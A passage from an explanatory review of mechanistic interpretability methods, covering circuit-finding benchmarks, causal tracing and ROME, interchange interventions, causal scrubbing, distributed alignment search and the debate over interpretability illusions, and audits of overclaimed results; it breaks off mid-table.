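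The table shows CMD for two of the tasks. It also shows how well the methods recovered a known circuit trained into a separate model for the benchmark. A perfect recovery score is 1, and guessing gives about 0.5.

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 (CMD) | Indirect object, Qwen (CMD) | Multiple choice, Qwen (CMD) | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
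| Patch each connection separately | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| EAP with integrated gradients, inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| EAP with integrated gradients, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask over connections | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

EAP estimates the effect of patching each connection, for all connections at once, by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient. The versions with integrated gradients average the gradient over several points between the two inputs or activations. The version that varies the inputs did best overall across both scores, and several others were close.

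Patching each connection separately did surprisingly poorly, given that it measures the effects exactly while EAP only estimates them. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for it because it is slow, which may explain part of the gap. They also note that the effects of connections patched one at a time may not predict what happens when many change together, as with h₁ and h₂ in the toy network.

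Later in 2025, a competition based on the benchmark attracted eight new methods for finding circuits. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) found no clear winner. Averaging the scores of several methods worked well for CPR. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, it scored 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP with integrated gradients on the inputs. Another team discarded connections that helped on some samples of the data and hurt on others. This gave some of the best CMD scores, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama its CMD was 0.45, much worse than the 0.14 of the same EAP baseline.

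Methods with similar scores can find different circuits. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared the circuits found by EAP with integrated gradients and by RelP, a newer method that *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also tried on MIB's Llama tasks. The choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. Of the heads and blocks that appeared in either method's circuit for a task, only 23% appeared in both, while EAP circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%.

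The benchmark's circuit track tests only whether a method locates the circuit. A circuit can have an excellent CMD even if nobody understands what its components do or how they fit together. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that people still do most of the explaining.

### Causal tracing and ROME

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) try to locate facts in a model as a first step towards editing them. Their method for locating a fact, causal tracing, is a sufficiency test. They add random noise to the representation of the subject, such as "The Space Needle", which makes the model much less likely to place it in Seattle. They then restore one internal state to its noise-free value and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

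Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention later carries these facts to the end of the prompt.

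Their editing method, ROME, treats a weight matrix W in one of these blocks as a memory. A vector k that represents the subject goes in, and a vector Wk that carries facts about it comes out. ROME searches for an output v that makes the model give the new answer, then changes the matrix to

Ŵ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying the edited matrix by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, so the subject now retrieves the new fact. The matrix C describes the inputs the block usually receives, and including it keeps changes to other memories small.

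In a test of 7,500 false facts, the edited GPT-2 XL preferred the false answer on nearly all the edited prompts and on 96.4% of paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects, it preferred the correct answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits worked best in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, which Meng and colleagues took as confirmation that the facts were stored there.

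The edits had narrower effects than a change of belief would. Meng and colleagues point out that "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and its reverse need separate edits. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) found that ROME scored much lower on tests of symmetry and synonyms than on the edited statement.

### Whether tracing shows where to edit

Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether tracing a particular fact shows which layer to edit to change it. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and used ROME to edit each one at several layers. They measured success as the increase in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible increase.

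At layer 6, ROME's default, edits were slightly less successful where tracing had found a larger effect (correlation −0.13). In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, which may have left little variation in success for tracing to predict. However, Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success, including performance on paraphrases, with other editing methods, and with other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

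The relationship was clearest when the edit had to make the model give the correct answer despite noise in the subject's name. This task is almost the same as causal tracing, but the tracing results explained only about 3% more of the variation, and ignoring them and choosing an early or middle layer still worked better.

Tracing measures which states carry information about the fact during a run, while the success of an edit depends on where a change can override that information. Hase and colleagues therefore do not conclude that the tracing was wrong. A transformer builds up its answer over many layers, so a strong enough change in one layer may outweigh what the others contribute. Tracing also helped Meng and colleagues find the best position in the text for an edit, although it did not identify the best layer.

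### Edits at random locations

An edit that works at the predicted place can seem to confirm the prediction. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested how strong this evidence is, using Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads, and 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions.

Following an earlier method, researchers trained a probe on each head to distinguish true answers from false ones, chose the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, and added a "truthful" direction to those heads' outputs. The model's answers improved much more than when they did the same with 16 random heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). By the usual standards, this is strong evidence that truthfulness is located in the chosen heads.

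But the method used the same activations to choose the heads and to calculate the directions, so it may have found better directions for those heads. Wang and Veitch therefore used training to search for the best edit at each set of heads. With these edits, editing the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as fine-tuning all the heads, and in many cases editing the 16 random heads did too.

In a further test, 24 random heads were edited one at a time. Five of these single-head edits each worked as well as fine-tuning all the heads, though none of the five heads had an accurate probe. One likely reason is that attention heads all add their outputs to the same running total, so a trained change to almost any head can push that total in a useful direction.

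The chosen heads kept a small advantage when the model compared fixed answers instead of writing its own. They may therefore be connected to what the model treats as true, but the experiment is too limited to establish this.

Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit alone cannot show where a behaviour is located. They studied only one model and one behaviour, but one clear counterexample is enough to show that the inference is unsafe. Other interventions can still provide evidence about location. Patching with values from an ordinary run tests values that the model itself computed, whereas an optimised edit can create a new way of producing the behaviour. A successful edit is also more informative if equally well-optimised edits at other locations fail.

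A successful edit shows only that changing this part of the model in this way changes the behaviour. That is enough for someone who wants to correct a fact and has checked for side effects. Causal tracing separately supports the claim that restoring certain states helps restore the answer when the subject's name is corrupted. Neither result shows that the fact is stored only in the part edited or restored, or that this is the best place to edit. A truthfulness monitor that reads only the 16 chosen heads would need its own evidence, because changing a single head elsewhere can alter how truthfully the model answers.

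## Testing whether a proposed algorithm matches the network

Finding the heads that make a model refuse toxic requests does not show whether they combine several signs of toxicity into one score or react to each sign separately. Choosing between these explanations requires testing a claim about the algorithm the heads use.

Researchers usually test a proposed algorithm by making matching changes to the network and to a small program that implements the algorithm, then checking whether the two outputs still agree.

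### Causal abstraction

The theory behind this test is causal abstraction, which defines when a simple causal model correctly summarises a detailed one. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) gives a compact definition that uses an alignment between the network and the algorithm. The alignment divides the network's variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable Z of the algorithm and one for everything the algorithm leaves out. It also includes a function for each Z that converts the values in its group into a value of Z. Together these functions form a map τ from states of the network to states of the algorithm.

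Let i be an intervention that sets all the variables in one or more groups, and let ω(i) be the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is a constructive causal abstraction of the network if, for every such i,

τ(state of the network after i) = state of the algorithm after ω(i)

In other words, changing the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the change and making it in the algorithm.

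In the toy network from earlier, h₁, h₂ and h₃ all copy the input x, and y = h₁ OR h₂. Suppose the proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, X, which copies the input and becomes the output. We assign h₁ and h₂ to X, leave out h₃, and convert the units' values to a value of X with X = h₁ OR h₂. Setting h₁ and h₂ to (1, 0) then corresponds to setting X to 1, and both the network and the algorithm output 1. They also agree for the other three combinations, so the abstraction is exact. If we assigned only h₁ to X, the match would fail, because when x = 1, setting h₁ to 0 leaves the network's output at 1 but changes the algorithm's output to 0.

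### Interchange interventions

For a language model, nobody can write down the conversion functions, because that would require knowing what every possible activation means. An interchange intervention avoids this problem by taking its values from real runs:

1. Run the algorithm and the network on a base input and on a source input.
2. In the algorithm's base run, replace one variable with its value from the source run, and compute the output.
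3. In the network's base run, replace the matching activations with those from the source run, and compute the output.
4. Check whether the two outputs agree.

The Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers first and stores their sum in a hidden unit, L3. The base input is 1, 3, 5 and the source input is 4, 5, 6. In the source run, L3 should hold 4 + 5 = 9, so copying its value into L3 in the base run should give 9 + 5 = 14. If the network does output 14, this is one piece of evidence for the hypothesis. An output of 9 would suggest that L3 plays no part in this calculation, and an output of 15 would suggest that it holds the sum of all three numbers.

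Interchange accuracy is the proportion of base and source pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same output after the swap. The table shows the interchange accuracy for the toy network when testing the claim that a given unit, or pair of units, carries x.

| Base | Source | Algorithm's output | Network, h₁ swapped | Network, h₁ and h₂ swapped | Network, h₃ swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
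| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Interchange accuracy | | | 75% | 100% | 50% |

The idle unit h₃ scores 50% because in half of the pairs the base and source are the same, so the output should not change. If 90% of inputs were 1 and the pairs were random, h₃ would score 82% and h₁ would score 91%. An interchange accuracy therefore needs a baseline, such as the score for swapping nothing. If we count only the two pairs where the output should change, h₁ scores 50% and h₃ scores 0%.

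Swapping all three units together also scores 100%, so a perfect score does not show that every unit in the group is needed. It also does not confirm each step of the algorithm. Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that interchange accuracy uses only the algorithm's final output and ignores its variables and mechanisms. In an extreme case, a network that always outputs 1 would match any algorithm that always outputs 1, regardless of the algorithm's intermediate steps.

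### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing also swaps activations between runs, but it makes only those swaps that should not matter if the hypothesis is true. It works as follows:

1. For each part that supposedly holds a variable, take its activation from a random input on which that variable has the same value.
2. For each part that supposedly plays no role, take its activation from any random input.
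3. Measure the network's average loss, a measure of its errors, after all these swaps.

The result is often expressed as the share of performance recovered:

(L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_original)

L_original is the loss without any swaps, L_scrubbed is the loss with them, and L_random is the loss when the network's outputs are shuffled among the inputs.

Suppose both inputs to the toy network are equally likely, and the loss is the proportion of inputs for which y differs from x. Then L_original is 0 and L_random is 0.5. If the hypothesis is that h₁ and h₂ carry x and h₃ is irrelevant, only h₃ can receive a different value, so the loss stays at 0 and the share recovered is 100%.

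If the hypothesis is that only h₁ matters, h₂ takes a value r from a random input. The output becomes x OR r, which is wrong a quarter of the time, when x is 0 and r is 1, so the share recovered is 50%. If the hypothesis is that only h₃ matters, and h₁ and h₂ take their values from the same random input, the output is r, which is wrong half the time, so the share recovered is 0%.

Whether scrubbing rejects a hypothesis can depend on which quantity is averaged. Under the h₃ hypothesis, the average output after scrubbing is 0.5, the same as in the normal network. A researcher who compared average outputs instead of average losses would accept this false hypothesis, because the errors in the two directions cancel out.

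### Hypotheses that pass one test and fail the other

One false hypothesis is that all three units carry x and that y is 1 if at least two of them are 1. Causal scrubbing lets each unit receive a value only from an input with the same x, so nothing changes and the hypothesis passes. An interchange intervention exposes the error. Under this hypothesis, copying a 1 into h₁ when the base input is 0 should leave the output at 0, because only one unit is 1, but the network outputs 1.

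More generally, any hypothesis that every part of the network holds the whole input will pass causal scrubbing, because it rules out every informative swap. Researchers can make a hypothesis harder to refute by claiming that more of the network matters, so a good score means little unless we know how many swaps the hypothesis allowed.

Interchange interventions can also miss errors, particularly when researchers swap only one variable at a time. Suppose a network has five units that each detect whether a number is between 10 and 20, and it outputs their majority verdict. Under a false hypothesis, two of the units check only that the number is at least 10, two check only that it is at most 20, the fifth checks both, and the output is "yes" if at least four units are active.

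Swapping any single unit gives the same output in the network and the false algorithm. If the base number is in the range, at least four units stay active, so both output "yes". If it is outside, at most one unit is active in the network and at most three in the algorithm, so both output "no".

Causal scrubbing reveals the difference. When the input is 15, the hypothesis allows the two "at least 10" units to take their values from a run on 25, and the two "at most 20" units to take theirs from a run on 5. All four are inactive in those runs, so the network's answer changes to "no". Interchange interventions can also reveal the error if researchers swap two variables at once. For example, copying the two "at least 10" units from a run on 15 into a run on 5 gives four active units in the algorithm but only two in the network.

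Causal scrubbing can also mix more inputs than swaps in the original network allow. If one unit feeds two later units, scrubbing treats it as two copies, which can take their values from different inputs. This makes the test stricter in some cases, but the number of copies can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

A third approach checks each step separately, using explicit conversion functions. Its simplest form uses values from ordinary runs. In the toy network, that form would accept h₁ alone as the explanation, since y always equals h₁ when nobody intervenes. This explanation may be enough for understanding how the output could have arisen on normal inputs, but not for switching the behaviour off.

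Geiger and colleagues describe causal scrubbing, circuit analysis and several other methods in the common language of causal abstraction. This makes it easier to combine the methods' strengths. For example, a researcher can test swaps that should change the output as well as swaps that shouldn't, and can change several variables at once.

### Using the test as a training objective

Interchange interventions show how Reber and colleagues' proposal to turn evaluation criteria into learning objectives can work.

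Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a variable that may be spread over many units. Let h_b and h_s be the activations from the base and source runs, and let A be a matrix whose rows are perpendicular directions of length 1. DAS swaps only the part of the activations that lies along those directions:

h_new = AᵀA h_s + (I − AᵀA) h_b

Training adjusts A to make the algorithm's answer y* more likely after the swap, by minimising the sum of −log p(y* | b, h = h_new) over many pairs. The network's weights stay the same.

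In the toy network, intervening along the single direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 copies the source's value into both h₁ and h₂ and leaves h₃ unchanged, so interchange accuracy is 100%. No single unit scores above 75%, so a search restricted to single units would miss the variable.

Interchange intervention training changes the network itself. In the Stanford AI Lab's addition example, the network is trained to answer ordinary questions and also to output 14 when someone puts the sum 4 + 5 into L3 during the run on 1, 3, 5. Causal proxy models are separate networks trained to imitate an existing model's behaviour, including how its output changes when a concept in the text changes. One version makes the change in the input, and another uses interchange intervention training to tie the concept to a particular internal part. Both achieved the best results at the time on the restaurant-review benchmark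 CEBaB.

| Method | What training adjusts | What it optimises | What researchers should hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | The directions to swap | Agreement with the algorithm after a swap | Pairs with new names, facts or wording, and separate pairs for choosing the layer and number of directions |
| Interchange intervention training | The network's weights | Correct ordinary answers and agreement with the algorithm after a swap | New inputs, and combinations of values that training never swapped |
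| Causal proxy models | A second network's weights | Agreement with the original model on texts and on edited versions of them | New pairs of texts, with the original model's outputs on both |

Success with DAS can support the claim that the network being studied implements the proposed algorithm. Interchange intervention training produces a new network that implements the algorithm, so its success is not evidence that the original network used it. A causal proxy model may predict the original model's behaviour accurately while working differently inside.

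Interchange intervention training can still be valuable when a developer can change the model. The Stanford AI Lab notes that a network can answer every test question correctly and still have imperfect interchange accuracy, which means its solution is unsystematic by the standard of the chosen algorithm. If safety or fairness depends on following that algorithm, the developer would not detect the problem from ordinary accuracy alone.

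### Whether a swap can create the variable it seems to find

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) raises the most debated objection to DAS. It argues that a swap along a well-chosen direction can change the output as expected by activating a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

Their example is a network with one input x, three hidden units and one output:

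h = (x, 0, x), y = 2h₂ + h₃

The network outputs x. Its first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second could change the output but is always 0, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. The third unit produces the output.

Swapping activations along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves the working unit, h₃, unchanged. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the swap changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping h₃ would give the same output. This happens because the disconnected unit has different values for the two inputs, and the swap transfers part of that difference to the dormant unit.

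Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the task about John and Mary. They used DAS to find a direction that encodes the order of the two names, then measured how much a swap along it reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| What they swapped | Reduction in preference | Wrong name chosen |
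|---|---|---|
| All of one MLP layer's hidden activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in those activations | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output. When Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part of the direction found there, it kept most of its effect, and they consider it genuine. The MLP direction lost most of its effect in the same test. Its large original effect is also suspicious because swapping all the activations in the layer had almost no effect.

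Such a layer has 3,072 hidden activations but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its hidden activation space are disconnected from its output. Makelov and colleagues expect similar false variables in most MLP layers between two communicating components. They also show that an edit like ROME's can work through a dormant pathway, which may explain why edits succeed in layers where tracing finds little sign of the fact.

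### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that the effects it describes are real facts about how networks represent information, and that the proposed check can reject directions that everyone agrees are genuine.

They apply the check to h₃ in Makelov and colleagues' example. Removing the disconnected part of the direction (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). A swap along this vector, with inputs 1 and 5 as before, gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The check would therefore classify the working unit as an illusion.

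This calculation depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length, but Makelov and colleagues define a swap along a direction of length 1. Rescaling the vector to that length gives (0, 2, 1)/√5. A swap along it changes the hidden units to (1, 1.6, 1.8), for an output of 5, so the working unit passes. The supposedly illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes, because removing its disconnected part leaves the same direction. Wu and colleagues therefore seem right that the check is unreliable in this example, though for a different reason. The output depends on only one direction, so the check cannot distinguish the working unit from the supposedly illusory direction. This problem is less severe in GPT-2, where up to 768 directions affect the layer's output.

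Both sides also recognise that the labels "genuine" and "dormant" depend on the coordinates used to describe the toy network. Rotating those coordinates can make the illusory direction look like the working unit. Makelov and colleagues reply that in a real model, a similar change of coordinates would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream. This is a good reason to treat the distinction as more meaningful in real models, as long as the division into components is itself meaningful.

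Wu and colleagues interpret the interchange accuracy of about 4% in GPT-2 as a failure to find anything. They note that a measure of the model's preference can change a lot when its behaviour hardly changes. For example, moving the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the preference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components may contribute to the same function, so one that consistently removes half of the preference matters even if it can't change the answer alone.

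Interchange accuracy would have kept researchers from claiming that the MLP layer holds the order of the names. The preference measure alone would not have, so researchers using it also need to compare its result with the result of swapping the whole layer.

Wu and colleagues make a stronger criticism of a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer. Many directions could do this, and it is an uninteresting algorithm to test. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

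They also ran DAS themselves on the task with names. It reached about 70% interchange accuracy in the residual stream at the layer where Makelov and colleagues found the genuine direction. In the same layer, it reached 48% on the attention block's output, 0% on each attention head alone, and less than 20% on the two most important heads together. This suggests that the information is spread across many heads, including some that a search for individually important heads would miss.

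### Unrestricted mappings

DAS uses only linear mappings between activations and variables, but causal abstraction also allows nonlinear ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, considered any reversible mapping. They proved that under certain conditions, a perfect mapping exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task, at least for interventions whose values come from real inputs.

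Their proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has activations that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

An unrestricted mapping can itself perform the algorithm's computation. Since each input produces a unique activation, the mapping can effectively identify the base and source inputs after a swap. It can then output an activation that the rest of the network turns into whatever answer the algorithm requires. The third assumption ensures that such an activation exists. None exists for the idle unit h₃ in the earlier toy network, because changing h₃ never affects the output, so no mapping could make h₃ carry x.

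Sutter and colleagues then tested whether a computer can learn such mappings. In one task, a small trained network judged whether the items matched in both of two pairs or in neither. With linear mappings, the network appeared to lose the intermediate comparisons in its third layer. With flexible non-linear mappings, interchange accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, and it was over 80% even for a network with random weights.

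They found the same problem in language models from the Pythia family. The algorithm recorded whether the two names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA and used that order to choose the answer. Non-linear mappings matched it perfectly to untrained models, although those models could not do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the most flexible mapping scored almost 100% throughout training. Linear mappings came close to a perfect score only when the model was fully trained.

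Despite these results, a flexible mapping can still fail some tests, because the proof shows only that a mapping exists, not that it can be learned from limited data. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the learned mapping failed. Ordinary held-out sentences had not exposed the problem because they reused names from the training data. New names are therefore a much better test of a claim about name order than new sentences alone.

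### Why restricting the mapping is an assumption

Requiring linear mappings avoids the theorem, but it assumes that the network represents the variable linearly. Swapping individual neurons requires the stronger assumption that different variables occupy different neurons. If either assumption is wrong, an algorithm may score low even though the network implements it.

The evidence for linear representations in language models is considerable but incomplete. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports non-linear representations in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, and a disputed example in a model trained on the board game Othello. Its authors knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. This supports starting with linear mappings, though researchers who mostly search for linear representations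 will mostly miss non-linear ones.

A linear mapping can also mislead. The dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues describe are linear. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the network's accuracy on the task, which suggests that the mappings had partly learned the task.

Sutter and colleagues compare the dilemma to the older debate about probes, where a more flexible classifier is more accurate but may compute more of the answer itself. They find no general rule for choosing the right flexibility. A researcher can at least report scores for several kinds of mapping and run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights. A gap in scores between the trained and random networks is most informative if it remains on new names or facts.

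### Comparing methods on MIB

MIB compares circuits and also has a track for methods that locate causal variables. Mueller and colleagues supply the algorithm and the input pairs, and each method must find where the network holds a given variable.

The pairs need to separate variables that usually change together. In a multiple-choice question, the algorithm first finds the position of the correct option and then outputs its letter. Suppose the correct option is fourth in the base question and second in the source question, and the two questions use different letters. Swapping in the source question's position should make the model give the base question's second letter, while swapping in the source question's answer should make it give the source question's letter. If both questions used A, B, C and D, both results would be B.

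The table shows interchange accuracy as a percentage, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses. Every method except DAS and whole-vector replacement learns a mask that selects useful units from a given set.

| Method | Position, simple questions (Gemma-2) | Position, science questions (Gemma-2) | City's continent (Gemma-2) | Carried digit (Llama-3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 79 (96) | 76 (88) | 75 (84) | 52 (66) |
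| Mask over neurons | 56 (76) | 63 (80) | 63 (65) | 52 (64) |
| Mask over main directions of variation | 55 (74) | 64 (81) | 63 (65) | 47 (61) |
| Mask over SAE features | 48 (57) | 54 (70) | 64 (70) | 41 (60) |
| Replace the whole vector | 43 (69) | 43 (74) | 48 (64) | 35 (46) |

DAS did best overall, and SAE features were no better than ordinary neurons. DAS has an advantage because it creates directions for the variable being tested, while the masks can only select from existing units. The simple multiple-choice task has only 50 examples in each test set, so small differences there may be due to chance.

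Replacing the whole vector scored up to 100% when the variable was the final answer, because a late layer's activations already contain that answer. It did much worse on the city task, where changing a city's continent should not affect its language. High scores are therefore more convincing when the method has to separate the variable from others in the same activations.

All the methods struggled with addition. The proposed algorithm carries a 1 when the last digits add up to 10 or more. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, replacing the base's carried 1 with the source's 0 should change the answer from 42 to 32. Mueller and colleagues considered the results for Gemma-2 no better than chance and saw only faint signs of success in Llama-3.1. They suggest that the models may not use a carried digit, or may represent it non-linearly. The benchmark cannot distinguish these explanations,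 since a failed search is evidence against the combination of algorithm, location and type of mapping as a whole.

Arad and colleagues report that one team in the 2025 competition based on MIB improved on the earlier scores with low-dimensional and non-linear projections. Given Sutter and colleagues' results, a higher score from a non-linear method is hard to interpret without a comparison with random networks. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) instead divided activations by their local geometry, without using the algorithm, and then learned a mask over the resulting parts. This method consistently beat other unsupervised methods on the multiple-choice and city tasks and often came close to supervised ones.

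In Muratore and Mathis's method, the researcher specifies the possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them, rather than a complete algorithm. For a multiple-choice question, the possible answers are the four letters in order, and the rule is to choose the base question's letter at the source question's position. That position comes from the model's own probabilities. If the model gives the second letter a probability of 0.70 and the other three 0.05 each, the second position receives 0.70/0.85, or about 82%, of the weight in the training target.

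This method doesn't need correct answers, and it performed about as well as DAS on MIB with the same amount of data and training. Muratore and Mathis used only linear mappings because of Sutter and colleagues' theorem. The method still depends on the researcher's knowledge of the task, since listing the possible answers for the carried digit means working out the sum both with and without the carry.

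Taking the targets from the model also lets researchers study its mistakes. MIB excludes examples that the model gets wrong, so a high MIB score supports an algorithm only for examples the model gets right. On science questions, Muratore and Mathis's method predicted the model's own answers, including wrong ones, better than directions trained on the correct answers did.

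## Stating the result and its assumptions

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found both partly right, but their methods differed too much for a direct comparison. Readers can resolve such a conflict only if researchers say which claim they tested, how they tested it and what they assumed.

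### Wording that goes beyond the method

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of how researchers word their claims. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models, published between 2021 and 2026. For each claim, an annotator recorded which rung of the causal ladder the method reaches and which rung the wording suggests. The difference is the gap:

gap = max(0, claim rung − method rung)

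The main annotator was a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, under human oversight. Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 86 had no gap, 76 had a gap of one rung and 23 had a gap of two. The wording of 53.5% of these claims therefore allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supports (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%). Joshi and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling whole papers, because claims from the same paper are not independent.

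The table shows the typical patterns, with wording that would fit each method.

| Method | Typical wording | Gap | Wording that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | "The model encodes X" | 2 | X is decodable from this layer |
| SAE feature activity | "The model represents X" | 2 | This feature is active on text about X |
| Attention weights | "This head performs X" | 2 | This head attends mostly to these words |
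| Activation patching | "This is the circuit for X" | 1 | Patching these components changes X on the tested prompts |
| Steering | "This vector controls X" | 1 | Adding this vector makes X more common |
| Ablation | "This head is necessary for X" | 1 | Ablating this head reduces X on the tested prompts |

The gaps were as common in abstracts as in the rest of the papers (53% in both), so lack of space in abstracts does not explain them. The average rate was highest in papers on circuit discovery (64%) and lowest in applied papers (35%). Applied papers more often report how well a method works ("probes fail to generalise") than what the model does internally.

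Some gaps may be harmless, since "the circuit" can mean "the circuit we found". Of the 99 claims with a gap, 12 had one only because of such a phrase or a conventional verb. Counting those 12 as having no gap lowers the rate to 47.0%. The annotators also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes".

To check the annotations, Joshi and colleagues had seven language models classify all 186 claims again from a fixed prompt. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.66 for the method's rung and 0.56 for the claim's rung, which is below their preset threshold of 0.6. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% to 66% depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 found gaps in 41.9% of claims this time, compared with 53.5% in the main annotation. The models were also trained on much of the same literature, so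 they may share biases.

The study's codebook places "encodes" on the counterfactual rung, but its closing checklist lists "X encodes Y" as an association. By the checklist's standard, a probing result reported as "encodes" has no gap, which makes the 53.5% less reliable. The inconsistency also shows how little agreement there is on what the word means, which is a good reason to write "is decodable from" instead.

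Joshi and colleagues warn that the gap rate does not measure whether findings are wrong or what their authors meant. One paper they used to calibrate the annotations claimed to have "fully" worked out an algorithm. That claim goes beyond what its methods can show, but several groups have replicated its results.

The wording of a result can also contradict the numbers. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which evaluates interpretability research by running its code as well as reading its text, gives an example in which a circuit was documented as evidence that "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although it retained −4.2% of the model's performance, which is worse than random.

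### Assumptions that papers leave out

Lin and Liu looked for a different omission, the failure to state identification assumptions. These are the conditions that must hold for a causal claim to follow from an experiment. In econometrics, researchers who claim a causal effect normally state them near the start of the paper. People still dispute the assumptions, but stating them has given critics something definite to test.

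Lin and Liu first audited ten well-known interpretability papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five used a validation score, such as a circuit's faithfulness, to support a causal claim without separately stating the claim's assumptions, and three more did so in part. The two papers that clearly separated the score from the assumptions were both critiques of existing methods.

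In a larger audit, two human coders reviewed 30 papers. Again, none had a section dedicated to its assumptions. Between 19 and 26 of the papers gave a validation score instead of stating the assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders. Under the stricter rule, this was true of all six papers on SAEs but only two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that published warnings about misleading patching results have made researchers in that area more careful.

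In the larger audit, the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, and an abstract would rarely show whether the paper has a section on assumptions. The result of 0 out of 30 therefore adds little to the 0 out of 10 from the first audit, which searched the main texts but used a single coder. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately rather than at random, so neither audit shows how common the problem is across the field.

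Agreement between coders was also low. Cohen's kappa, another measure on which 0 means chance agreement, was 0.43 for the use of validation scores and 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu argue that the 0.26 supports their case, since clearly stated assumptions would have been easy to code. Unclear statements may be part of the reason, but coders who see only abstracts would probably disagree anyway.

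### Validation is not identification

Lin and Liu summarise their argument as "Validation is not identification." A validation score gives the result of an intervention, but identifying a mechanism means explaining why that result supports it over the alternatives.

In the toy network, copying a 1 into h₁ when the input is 0 gets a perfect score if the rule is y = h₁ and also if it is y = h₁ OR h₂, so a perfect score does not prove that h₁ is the only route to the output.

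Lin and Liu list the assumptions that four common scores leave untested.

| Method | Usual score | Untested assumption | Why the score doesn't test it |
|---|---|---|---|
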